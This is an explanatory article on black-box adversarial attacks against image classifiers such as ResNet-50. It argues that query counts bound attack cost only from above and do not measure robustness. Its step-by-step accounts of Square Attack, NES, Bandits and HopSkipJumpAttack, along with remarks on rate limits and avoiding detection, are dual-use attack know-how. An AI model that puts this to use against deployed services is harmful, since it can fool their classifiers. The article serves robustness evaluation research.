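# Query counts of black-box attacks as a measure of model robustness

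## Black-box attacks and what a query count measures

In a black-box attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning model err by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without being able to look inside it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The attacker changes a picture slightly, submits it, reads the answer, adjusts the change and submits again, until the model returns a wrong label. Each submission is a query, and papers on such attacks typically report how many queries the attack needed. A large number may mean that the model is robust, or only that the particular attack was inefficient.

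### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier *f* computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The running example is a photograph of a tabby cat, classified by ResNet-50. This 50-layer neural network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its input *x* is a list of 150,528 numbers, made up of three colour values for each of the photograph's 224 × 224 pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network outputs 1,000 scores, and "tabby cat" has the highest.

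An adversarial example is a slightly changed copy, *x* + δ, of an input *x* that the network gets wrong. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, writes the condition as *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *c*(*x*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where *c*(*x*) is the correct label and ε is the perturbation limit. Without this limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a fire engine.

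The limit means little without a way to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For the cat photograph, an ℓ2 distance of 2.3 amounts to roughly one and a half steps per colour value, which few people would notice.

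The attacker's goal matters as much as the limit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the cat any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as "fire engine". In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) ran both kinds against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. After 1,000 queries per photograph, the median ℓ2 distance from the original was 9.75 for the untargeted attack and 71.99 for the targeted one. A query count is nearly impossible to interpret without the attack's goal, norm and limit.

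### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the network's weights, which other attackers lack. With them, the attacker can compute gradients, the directions in which a small change to the picture raises the network's error fastest, and follow them to an adversarial example without querying the deployed model.

In a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each label. If its confidence in "tabby cat" drops from 0.91 to 0.88, the attacker knows that the last change helped. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the top label, which stays "tabby cat" however close the picture gets to the decision boundary and changes only when the picture crosses it. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that reports only a match or a mismatch. Many commercial services fall between the two, returning scores for a few of the most likely labels.

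Some attackers cannot query the target at all. Suya and colleagues describe a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detector but cannot submit trial files to it. The attacker can build or download a surrogate model, use white-box methods to craft an adversarial example against it, and hope that the target misclassifies it too. Researchers call this a transfer attack. A successful one has a query count of zero. Other attackers combine the two approaches, using a surrogate to help choose their queries to the target.

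Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. An attacker with no queries has only prior knowledge, while one with unlimited queries eventually learns the classifying function exactly, which for this purpose is as good as having the weights. The question is then how many queries an attacker needs.

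### The measured count and the minimum count

Q_A(*f*, *x*, ε) is the number of queries that attack A, starting from input *x*, makes to model *f* before it finds an adversarial example within ε of *x*. If A never finds one, the count is infinite. In practice, experimenters stop the attack at a query budget (25,000 per image for Chen and colleagues) and record a failure if it has not succeeded. Most attacks make random choices, so Q_A varies from run to run.

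Q_A has an attack in its name. To get a quantity that belongs to the target, one would take the smallest count that any attack could achieve:

Q\*(*f*, *x*, ε) = the minimum of Q_A(*f*, *x*, ε) over all attacks A with the same knowledge.

The idea of counting an attacker's queries predates the attacks on deep networks. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), which builds on work by Lowd and Meek from 2005, defines a family of classifiers as searchable if some algorithm can find an evading input that is nearly optimal for the attacker, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the input's dimension. The longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), stresses that the attacker needs only one such input, not the whole decision boundary, and finding it can take far fewer queries than copying the model. Even so, as Ashtiani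 and colleagues observed in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), theorists had mostly asked whether adversarial examples exist and had said little about how hard they are to find.

The phrase "with the same knowledge" is necessary because the minimum over all conceivable programs would be zero for any vulnerable model. If an adversarial version of the cat photograph exists, it is a specific list of 150,528 numbers, and a program that already contains that list can attack the network successfully without making any queries.

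Głuch and Urbanke avoid this by specifying what the attacker does not know. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which a single attack achieves at least half of the damage possible with full knowledge of the model, with probability at least 0.99 over the training samples. A program with one answer written into it does not meet this requirement, because it works on one network but not on the others that the same procedure might have produced. If the attacker knew the sample and the learning algorithm were deterministic, the attacker could rebuild the network and the count would again be zero.

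Głuch and Urbanke count the queries needed to attack the whole data distribution, and they mention the number needed for one given point as an equally valid question. Q\* answers the second question. It is the fewest queries with which one attack reliably succeeds on *f* and, as the same precaution requires, on the other models that the attacker cannot tell apart from *f* beforehand. Even this ideal quantity therefore depends on what the attacker knows as well as on *f*. If the owner publishes the training data, Q\* can fall even though the network's weights have not changed.

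### Why a measured count is only an upper bound

Q\* is a minimum over a set of attacks, and any attack that somebody actually runs is one member of that set. So for every attack A with the stated knowledge,

Q\*(*f*, *x*, ε) ≤ Q_A(*f*, *x*, ε).

Testing attacks gives only an upper bound on Q\*, because nobody can run every possible attack, including those not yet invented. The bound is the number of queries with which an attack reliably succeeds, since a single lucky run can take fewer than Q\*.

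Chen and colleagues' results show how loose an upper bound can be. They ran three untargeted decision-based attacks against the same ResNet-50 and recorded the median ℓ∞ distance between the original photographs and the closest adversarial versions found so far.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
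| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

If ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), an attack has broken at least half of the photographs once its median perturbation falls below ε. HopSkipJumpAttack's median does so between 1,000 and 5,000 queries and Boundary Attack's between 5,000 and 20,000, while Opt Attack's is still far above ε after 20,000. All three attacks were run on the same network, but someone who had only Opt Attack would have reported that the typical photograph withstands more than 20,000 queries. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, HopSkipJumpAttack brought about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 after 1,000 queries, a rate that Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000.

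Because the query count is an upper bound on the number of queries needed, a low count is more informative than a high one. If an attack finds an adversarial version of the cat photograph in 800 queries, then 800 queries are enough, and no later discovery will change that. A high count may mean that adversarial examples are hard to find or that the attack is poor at finding them, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

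Comparing attacks with different access also shows that measured counts can differ from the minimum. More information can never raise Q\*, because an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use only the label. Measured results do not always follow this order. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries, on a model that returned the winning label and its confidence. They adapted *Square Attack* (2019), a strong score-based method, to this setting, and it clearly beat the previous best attack designed for that setting. But SignFlip, which used only the label, did better still over most of the range. This reflects how little work had gone into attacks that use the label and its confidence, not a property of the model.

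### Why people count queries anyway

There is a good practical case for counting queries, and the introduction to HopSkipJumpAttack sets out most of it. Online services limit how fast a customer may send requests. Chen and colleagues cite Google's image service, which then allowed 1,800 a minute. In 2026 Google Cloud still lists that limit for Product Search, one of its image services, and applies it to a whole project, regardless of how many machines send requests. At that rate, an attack that needs 20,000 queries per photograph takes about eleven minutes for one photograph, which is no great obstacle, but 77 days for 10,000. An attack that needs 5,000 queries per photograph would take 19 days for the same 10,000.

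Queries also cost money. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the first 1,000 images in a month as free and the next several million at $4.50 per thousand. An attack with 1,000 queries would cost nothing, and one with 20,000 would cost $85.50. These costs also apply to researchers who test public services, and Chen and colleagues list cheaper evaluation as a benefit of an efficient attack.

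The attacker also risks discovery, because a service can treat thousands of nearly identical images arriving within a few minutes as fraud and block the sender. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries a system flags as bad content hurt the attacker more than the rest, so a plain total can mislead. Some attackers face no limit on queries. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights but lets the attacker query the model freely. For that attacker, a count of 20,000 queries measures little beyond computing time.

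For these reasons, Chen and colleagues write that the number of queries "directly determines the level of the threat" from a decision-based attack. This seems right for a given attack on a rate-limited service. It does not follow that the number measures the model's robustness, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

That step seems to have a precedent in cryptography. Cryptographers rate ciphers by a work factor, which Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines as the estimated computing power and time needed to break the system. Work factors are usually given in bits. According to the *security strength* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, breaking a system with a strength of S bits takes roughly 2^S basic operations. On that scale, 20,000 queries come to about 14 bits and 1,000 queries to about 10, although a query and a cipher operation are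 different units.

But a work factor is itself an estimate based on the best attack known. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, separates changes in the price of computing from changes in the method of attack. Faster machines make a given attack cheaper without changing the security level, whereas a better method lowers it. Similarly, a cut in Google's fees would not change a query count, but a new attack would reduce it. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published the first key-recovery attack on the full version of AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, which lowered the estimate of its strength although the cipher had not changed. Schneier (2011), in *New Attack on AES*, reported that the attack takes 2^126.1 operations, against 2^128 for trying every key, and quoted a saying he had heard came from inside the NSA: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." NIST, in its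 call for ciphers that resist quantum computers, also expected significant uncertainty in its strength estimates, partly because new quantum algorithms may lead to new attacks.

### Two readings of the number

On one reading, the query count is a property of the model. It may overestimate Q\*, but it does so in much the same way for every model, so a network that takes 10,000 queries to break really is harder to break than one that takes 2,000. If this is right, different attacks should rank the same models in roughly the same order, and a better attack should lower all the counts without changing the ranking.

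Another interpretation is that the query count describes the attack, measuring how effective the best method tried so far is against this kind of target. If so, the ranking of models should change with the choice of attack, and a model that looked robust against one attack may be fooled in few queries by another.

In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 on a 20-layer ResNet and 0.48 on a much deeper DenseNet after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack reached 2.78 and 2.57. The distance differed about fivefold between attacks but by less than a fifth between models. This favours the second reading, but only weakly, because both networks were trained on the same data without any defence and may have differed little in robustness. The DenseNet was also slightly easier to attack with both methods, though agreement on two models is limited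 evidence.

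## How score-based attacks spend their queries

Two attacks on the same network can have very different query counts because they get different amounts of information from each query. The score-based attacks of 2017 and 2018 used the model's confidence scores to estimate the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without estimating a gradient.

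### One coordinate at a time

Let *L*(*x*) be a loss, a single number computed from the scores that falls as the network gets closer to an error. Its gradient has one entry for each colour value in the photograph, and entry *i* is the rate at which *L* changes when only value *i* changes. The attacker can estimate that entry by moving the value up and then down by a small amount *h*:

ĝᵢ = (*L*(*x* + *h*eᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *h*eᵢ)) / 2*h*,

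where eᵢ stands for a change of 1 in value *i* and no change elsewhere. Each evaluation of *L* takes one query, so each coordinate takes two. The cat photograph has 150,528 coordinates, which puts the price of one full gradient at 301,056 queries. An attack that follows the gradient needs a fresh one at every step, and it may take hundreds of steps.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula in an attack that never estimates a full gradient. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, minimising a function using only its values. The target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with larger inputs, for which estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead selects 128 coordinates at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their gradient entries, changes those 128 values and repeats.

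This is still slow on large images, so the attack first looks for a change 32 × 32 pixels in size and enlarges it to fit the photograph. That leaves 3,072 coordinates to search instead of 268,203. For a difficult image, the attack later moves to 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels and concentrates on the regions where the values have changed most so far.

ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs in untargeted attacks, using up to 1,500 rounds of 256 queries each, or 384,000 queries per photograph. A white-box attack succeeded on all 150 with changes only about a third as large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also took a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make the model label it "grand piano". The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

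### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the colour values at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies, or NES, an existing optimisation method. The attacker draws a direction *u*, a list of random numbers as long as the image, and queries the model at *x* + σ*u* and *x* − σ*u*, with σ = 0.001. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along *u*. Averaging over *m* such directions, each weighted by its slope, gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

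ĝ = (1/2*m*σ) Σⱼ [*L*(*x* + σ*u*ⱼ) − *L*(*x* − σ*u*ⱼ)] *u*ⱼ.

With 25 directions, an estimate takes 50 queries. The attack then moves every colour value a fixed distance up or down according to the sign of its entry in ĝ, reduces any total change larger than ε to ε, and estimates again.

This estimate is very crude. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Projecting a gradient in 150,528 dimensions onto 25 random directions gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the gradient is only about √(25/150,528), or 0.013. Still, on 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target labels and ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for 231 rough gradients, or for about 2% of one coordinate-by-coordinate gradient.

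A later experiment helps to explain why such rough estimates are good enough. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20% of the colour values the sign of the true gradient and the rest random signs, then took a single step of size 0.05. That step fooled the network on more than 60% of the images. An attack that takes hundreds of steps presumably needs far less accuracy at each one.

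The NES paper claims that its attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than gradient estimators such as ZOO. The claim is probably about right, but Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they made no direct comparison. ZOO minimises the ℓ2 size of the change to the input and runs for a fixed budget, while the NES attack works within an ℓ∞ limit and stops at the first success.

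### Shared structure between pixels and steps

*Prior Convictions* also proves that when the queries are far fewer than the coordinates, the NES estimate is almost as good as the least-squares estimate, which is the best available in a standard statistical sense. This leaves little room for improvement if the gradient could be any vector, as the proof assumes. Gradients of image classifiers are more predictable, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured two regularities that an attacker can use.

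The gradient changes little between steps of an attack. Successive gradients along an NES attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an attack that estimates each gradient from scratch discards information from earlier queries. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can divide the image into tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels would reduce the cat photograph's 150,528 unknowns to 9,408.

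The Bandits attack is named after a class of problems in which a player learns only the result of the action taken. It keeps a running guess *v* of the gradient, at the resolution of the tiles. In each round, the attack moves the image along *v*, then uses two queries to correct the guess. The queries test small steps along *v* + δ*u* and *v* − δ*u*, where *u* is a random direction, and *v* shifts towards whichever brought the image closer to being misclassified. Bandits takes a step for every two queries, while NES takes one for every 50.

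The researchers compared the attacks on Inception-v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 10,000 queries. These are the untargeted ℓ∞ results:

| Attack | Failed | Average queries when successful | Average on images that NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reusing earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, reusing steps and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

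The last column is the fairest comparison, because the better attacks also break harder images, which raises their average query counts. On the images that NES could break, the full version of Bandits needed about 40% as many queries as NES. *Square Attack* later reported an average of 957 queries and a failure rate of 3.4% for Bandits on the same network, after correcting an error in how the published code selected its test images.

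This does not contradict the optimality proof, which assumes the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any attacker who has studied other image classifiers knows something about it. A proof that an attack is optimal therefore gives a lower bound on Q\* only for attackers who know no more than the proof assumes.

### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack is a form of random search, a method that Rastrigin introduced in 1963. The attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss falls and discards it otherwise. Almost all of the attack's design concerns which changes to propose.

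1. The loss is the margin, *L*(*x̂*) = *f*_y(*x̂*) − max over *k* ≠ *y* of *f*_k(*x̂*), where *x̂* is the current image and *y* the correct label. If "tabby cat" scores 9.1 and the runner-up, "tiger cat", scores 6.4, the margin is 2.7. Once it becomes negative, the network has made an error and the attack stops.

2. The attack begins by covering the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each of the three colour channels goes up by ε or down by ε at random. Convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns, and on one of the networks tested the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images that the attack broke.

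3. In each iteration, the attack picks a square of side *h* at a random position, with every position equally likely. For each colour channel it draws either +2ε or −2ε and adds that amount to the channel throughout the square.

4. It then projects the result back into the permitted range by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1. The factor of 2 now makes sense. A value at *x* − ε that receives +2ε lands on *x* + ε, while a value already at *x* + ε overshoots and returns to where it was. Apart from values near pure black or white, every colour value stays at one of its two extremes, so the attack always uses the full perturbation limit.

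5. One query gives the margin of the new image. If it is lower than the best so far, the new image replaces the old one. A rejected proposal costs the same single query as an accepted one.

The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. A parameter *p* sets the fraction of the image that each square covers, so that *h* is the whole number closest to √(*p* · *w*²) for an image *w* pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 iterations, *p* halves after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For *w* = 224 and a starting value of *p* = 0.05, the schedule is:

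| After iteration | *p* | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.00625 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.003125 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015625 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00078125 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.00039063 | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.00019531 | 3 |

At first there are 175 × 175 possible positions and eight combinations of colour shifts, which gives 245,000 proposals. Large squares make quick, coarse progress, and small ones make fine adjustments later, much as gradient methods reduce their step size.

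The schedule also scales with the budget. With 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000, the first halving comes after iteration 1. A run with a budget of 1,000 therefore differs from the first 1,000 queries of a longer run. For this reason, *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) kept the number of iterations fixed in its main comparison.

The Square Attack paper measured how much the margin loss contributes to the attack's success. Cross-entropy, a common alternative, depends only on the probability of the correct label. Lowering that probability does not help much if the lost confidence spreads thinly over the 999 other labels. The margin loss also rewards raising the strongest competing label. On ResNet-50, with ε = 8/255 and up to 15,000 iterations, Square Attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy.

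The ℓ2 version needs a different update because an ℓ2 limit applies to the whole change, not to each colour value separately. It picks two square windows, removes the existing change from one, and uses the freed length to make a larger change in the other. The total length stays at ε, apart from any effect of the final clipping.

### Why it needs no gradient, and why squares work

Square Attack uses the scores only to decide which of two images has the lower margin, so it does not need the slope of the loss. ZOO and NES estimate slopes from input changes of 0.0001 or 0.001, and they get little information from a model whose scores are flat or erratic on that scale. Square Attack moves hundreds or thousands of colour values by 2ε at once, which is why it can still work on models with gradient masking, where attacks that estimate gradients often fail. But if a service rounded its scores so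 coarsely that the margin never moved before the label changed, Square Attack could not tell which changes helped.

The argument for squares is based on the first layer of a convolutional network, where each filter computes a weighted sum over a small window of *s* × *s* pixels and repeats this across the image. A change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole window. *Square Attack* proves that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square or the nearest shape to one contains the most complete windows.

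ResNet-50's first-layer filters are 7 pixels wide. A 50 × 50 square contains (50 − 7 + 1)² = 1,936 complete 7 × 7 windows, while a 20 × 125 rectangle of the same area contains 14 × 119 = 1,666. If the attacker scattered the same 2,500 pixels at random over the photograph, they would almost certainly fill no window. By this argument, being compact matters much more than being exactly square. The paper's ablation agrees, since rectangles did only slightly worse than squares and scattered pixels did far worse. But the proof only gives an upper bound on the change in the first layer, so the effect on the following 49 layers has to be tested by experiment.

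Using a single sign per colour across the square is justified separately, by the similarity between neighbouring pixels that Bandits also exploits. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pixel of an *h* × *h* square in one colour channel. An update of 2ε with the same sign at every pixel has an inner product with the gradient of size 2ε*h*², because all the contributions add up. If each pixel had its own random sign, most contributions would cancel, leaving a total on the order of 2ε*h*. For a square of side 50, the single-sign update's inner product is about 50 times larger. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, but its single-sign proposals suit the gradients that image classifiers tend to have.

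### What the convergence result covers

*Square Attack* also offers a convergence guarantee for random search. Let *g* be the loss as a function of the image, δₜ the update proposed at step *t*, and γₜ = γ/√*T* the step size in a run of *T* steps. The updates must average to zero. There must also be positive constants *C* and *c* such that

E‖δₜ‖² ≤ γₜ²*C* and E|⟨δₜ, *v*⟩| ≥ *c*γₜ‖*v*‖ for every direction *v*.

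The first condition limits the size of the updates, and the second requires them to have some component along every possible direction. If the gradient of *g* also changes at a rate of at most *M*, then

min over *t* ≤ *T* of E‖∇*g*(*x*ₜ)‖ ≤ (2 / *c*γ√*T*) · (*g*(*x*₀) − E*g*(*x*_T+1) + γ²*CM*/2).

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With enough steps, the search gets arbitrarily close to a point where the loss is flat.

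The attack that people run in practice violates the second of these conditions because it uses constant-colour squares. If *v* alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, the inner product of *v* with a 2 × 2 square of one colour is zero wherever the square lies. The theorem covers a variant that draws a separate random sign for every colour value in the square, but this variant needed about twice as many queries on average in the paper's experiments.

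The result also requires a smooth loss, which excludes networks such as ResNet-50 that use the piecewise-linear ReLU function. It also omits the projection back to within ε. When it applies, it guarantees only a point where the loss is flat, which may not be an adversarial example. It therefore gives no upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs to succeed, and the evidence for Square Attack's efficiency is almost entirely experimental.

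### Square Attack's standing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who propose score-based attacks still tend to build on Square Attack or compare their results with it. Tariolle and Yger, for example, run an untargeted attack for a few iterations, then fix the highest-scoring wrong label as the target. This raised Square Attack's success rate with cross-entropy loss from 85.0% to 98.0% on ResNet-50, but did not improve the standard version, whose margin loss already tracks the wrong label with the highest score.

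Other work changes the space the attack searches. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions derived from the image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs Square Attack and similar methods on the compressed representation that an image generator turns into a picture, instead of on the pixels.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces RIBA, a direct competitor to Square Attack. RIBA needs more queries on average on ImageNet, but significantly fewer on the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, where Square Attack averaged 2,779. If that result holds up, the best attack depends on the image, and running both would give the tightest available bound on Q\*.

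*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) aims instead for smaller changes to the image. Its method achieved this on all three datasets tested, but on ImageNet it succeeded less often than Square Attack, which fooled the model on all 100 images. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes BruSLe, a 2024 method, as the state of the art for attacks that change only a few pixels.

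Several other attacks reduce the number of queries they need by doing work beforehand. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes three of them, CGAttack, MCGAttack and DifAttack, which learn from surrogate models what adversarial changes look like and then use queries to adapt that knowledge to the target. Many such methods need extra training or a surrogate that resembles the target. A lower count from one of them is a bound for an attacker with more information, so it does not show that Square Attack used its queries inefficiently given the information it had.

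Square Attack remains the usual baseline. It is part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness. *Random Logit Scaling*, which proposes a defence, describes Square Attack as very powerful and says that it needs only a few dozen queries. However, the attack's strength depends on its settings. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) used a targeted version with the margin loss and noted that cross-entropy could have made it stronger, since the margin loss may be less efficient when the target label is fixed.

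The RIBA paper concludes that Square Attack's striped start is inefficient against vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of relying on stacks of convolutional filters. Any such weakness seems to slow the attack more than it reduces its eventual success. In Tariolle and Yger's tests with cross-entropy and 10,000 iterations, Square Attack broke all 100 images on the transformer ViT-B/16 and 81 of 100 on ResNet-50.

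## How decision-based attacks spend their queries

Square Attack keeps a change to the cat photograph if the margin drops from 2.7 to 2.6. An attacker who sees only the label can't detect this drop. Close to the original photograph, nearly every small change leaves the label as "tabby cat", so the attacker can predict the result and learns almost nothing from the query. A yes-or-no result carries one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits when one of them has a probability of 99%. For small random changes, the two outcomes are equally likely only at the decision boundary.

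Decision-based attacks therefore start on the other side of the boundary, with an image whose label would be wrong for the cat, however little the image resembles it. The attacker spends the queries moving this image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. In an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the cat photograph itself, mixed with more and more random noise until the label changes. In a targeted attack with the label "fire engine", any photograph of a fire engine will do.

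### Boundary Attack as a random walk

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which it describes as the first effective decision-based attack on deep networks and natural images. The attack is a random walk with rejection. At each step, the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original the same, then queries the network. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct label.

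The attacker adjusts both step lengths as the attack proceeds. If the sideways step is short enough that the boundary looks flat at that scale, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the step, and otherwise lengthens it. The step towards the original image also has to shrink as the altered image gets closer to it, and the walk has converged when that step reaches zero.

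Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. Brendel and colleagues note that the changes to the image become too small to notice much earlier, so most of those queries went to imperceptible refinements. The attack is also wasteful because a rejected move shows that the boundary lies in that direction, but the attack uses this only to tune its step lengths. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJumpAttack to make fuller use of this information.

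### HopSkipJumpAttack step by step

Let φ(*x*′) be 1 if the network misclassifies the image *x*′ and −1 if it does not. (In a targeted attack, φ is 1 only if the network outputs the chosen label.) The sign of a score *S* determines φ. This score is the negative of the margin from Square Attack, so it is positive for misclassified images and zero on the boundary. The attacker wants the gradient of *S*, which at the boundary points straight into the misclassified region, but can observe only φ.

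Each iteration begins with a binary search along the line between the current misclassified image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats until it reaches an image *x*ₜ that is still misclassified but lies almost on the boundary.

Next comes the gradient estimate. The attacker draws *B* random directions *u*₁, …, *u*_B, each of length 1, and queries the network at *x*ₜ + δ*u*_b for each of them, where δ is small. The basic estimate is

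(1/*B*) Σ_b φ(*x*ₜ + δ*u*_b) *u*_b.

Directions that keep the label wrong count positively and the others negatively, so the average tends to point towards the misclassified side. This is a Monte Carlo estimate because it averages over a random sample of directions instead of all of them. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate's expected direction approaches that of the true gradient as δ shrinks, if *x*ₜ lies exactly on the boundary.

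In practice *x*ₜ lies slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half of the probes come back wrong. To correct for this, the attack subtracts a baseline φ̄, the average of the *B* answers:

ĝ = (1/(*B* − 1)) Σ_b (φ(*x*ₜ + δ*u*_b) − φ̄) *u*_b.

If 70 of 100 probes are misclassified, φ̄ is 0.4. Each of the 70 then gets a weight of 0.6, and each of the other 30 gets a larger weight, −1.4, because their outcome is rarer. At the boundary, subtracting the baseline φ̄ leaves the expected direction unchanged, and it reduces the random error once the imbalance exceeds roughly 1/√*B*, or 0.1 for 100 probes.

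The attacker then takes a step from *x*ₜ along ĝ, or along the signs of its entries if the goal is a small ℓ∞ distance. In iteration *t*, the first step tried has length ‖*x*ₜ − *x*‖/√*t*. If the resulting image is not misclassified, the attacker halves the step until it is. The new image lies deeper in the misclassified region than *x*ₜ, though it may be further from the cat photograph. The next iteration starts with a binary search along the line from this image to the photograph, which should cross the boundary at a point closer to the photograph than *x*ₜ.

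Under a convergence theorem for this scheme, the image approaches a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the closest point of a smooth boundary. The theorem assumes that the attacker has the true gradient and that the steps shrink faster than 1/√*t*, but the attack uses exactly 1/√*t*. The theorem helps to explain the design but doesn't limit the number of queries.

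Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, trace the ingredients of this design to attacks on digital watermarks, the invisible marks that owners hide in images. The attacker there cannot see inside the detector, which reports only whether the mark is present, and wants an unmarked image close to the marked one. Watermarking researchers had used binary search and gradient estimates at the boundary since the late 1990s, and Maho and colleagues consider HopSkipJumpAttack very similar to a watermark attack from 2006. If they are right, most of what was needed to get below Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries had already been published when that attack appeared in 2017, and the high count reflected researchers' unfamiliarity with the watermarking work as much as any property of ResNet-50.

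### The bill for ten iterations

The binary search has to stop very close to the boundary. In *d* dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so a random probe of length δ moves the image only about δ/√*d* perpendicular to the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack sets δ to 1/*d* of the distance between the misclassified image and the original, measured before the search, so this movement is about *d*^(−3/2) of that distance. If the search stopped much further from the boundary than this, nearly all the probes would return the same label and the attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

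The ℓ2 version therefore searches to a tolerance of *d*^(−3/2). For the cat photograph, with *d* = 150,528, that is one part in 58 million. Each query halves the part of the line left to search, so the search takes log₂(58 million), or about 26 queries. The ℓ∞ version uses a tolerance of *d*^(−2), which takes about 35 queries.

These tolerances only work if the attacker can submit numbers of any precision. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that real services expect ordinary 8-bit images, and that the smallest difference between two such images is orders of magnitude larger than the tolerances. The published query counts therefore apply to laboratory attacks, where the attacker can send unrounded values.

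The gradient estimates cost far more than the searches. Iteration *t* uses a batch of 100√*t* probes, so the batches grow from 100 in the first iteration to 316 in the tenth. Ten iterations use

100 × (√1 + √2 + … + √10) ≈ 2,250 queries

for gradients and about 260 for binary searches, plus a few for halving the step. Roughly nine queries in ten go on gradients. This agrees well with measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues, who ran the ℓ2 version against ResNet-50 and found that single probes took 93% of the queries and distance searches 7%.

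If the boundary is flat nearby and *x*ₜ lies exactly on it, the gradient estimate from a batch of *B* queries has a cosine similarity of about √(2*B*/π*d*) with the true gradient. For the cat photograph and a batch of 100, this is 0.021. NES, which uses scores, would test 50 directions in pairs with the same 100 queries and reach about 0.018. A label at the boundary is therefore about as useful as a score, because the attacker already knows that *S* is zero there and does not need a second query for comparison. The main disadvantage of not having scores is that the attacker must find the boundary again after every move.

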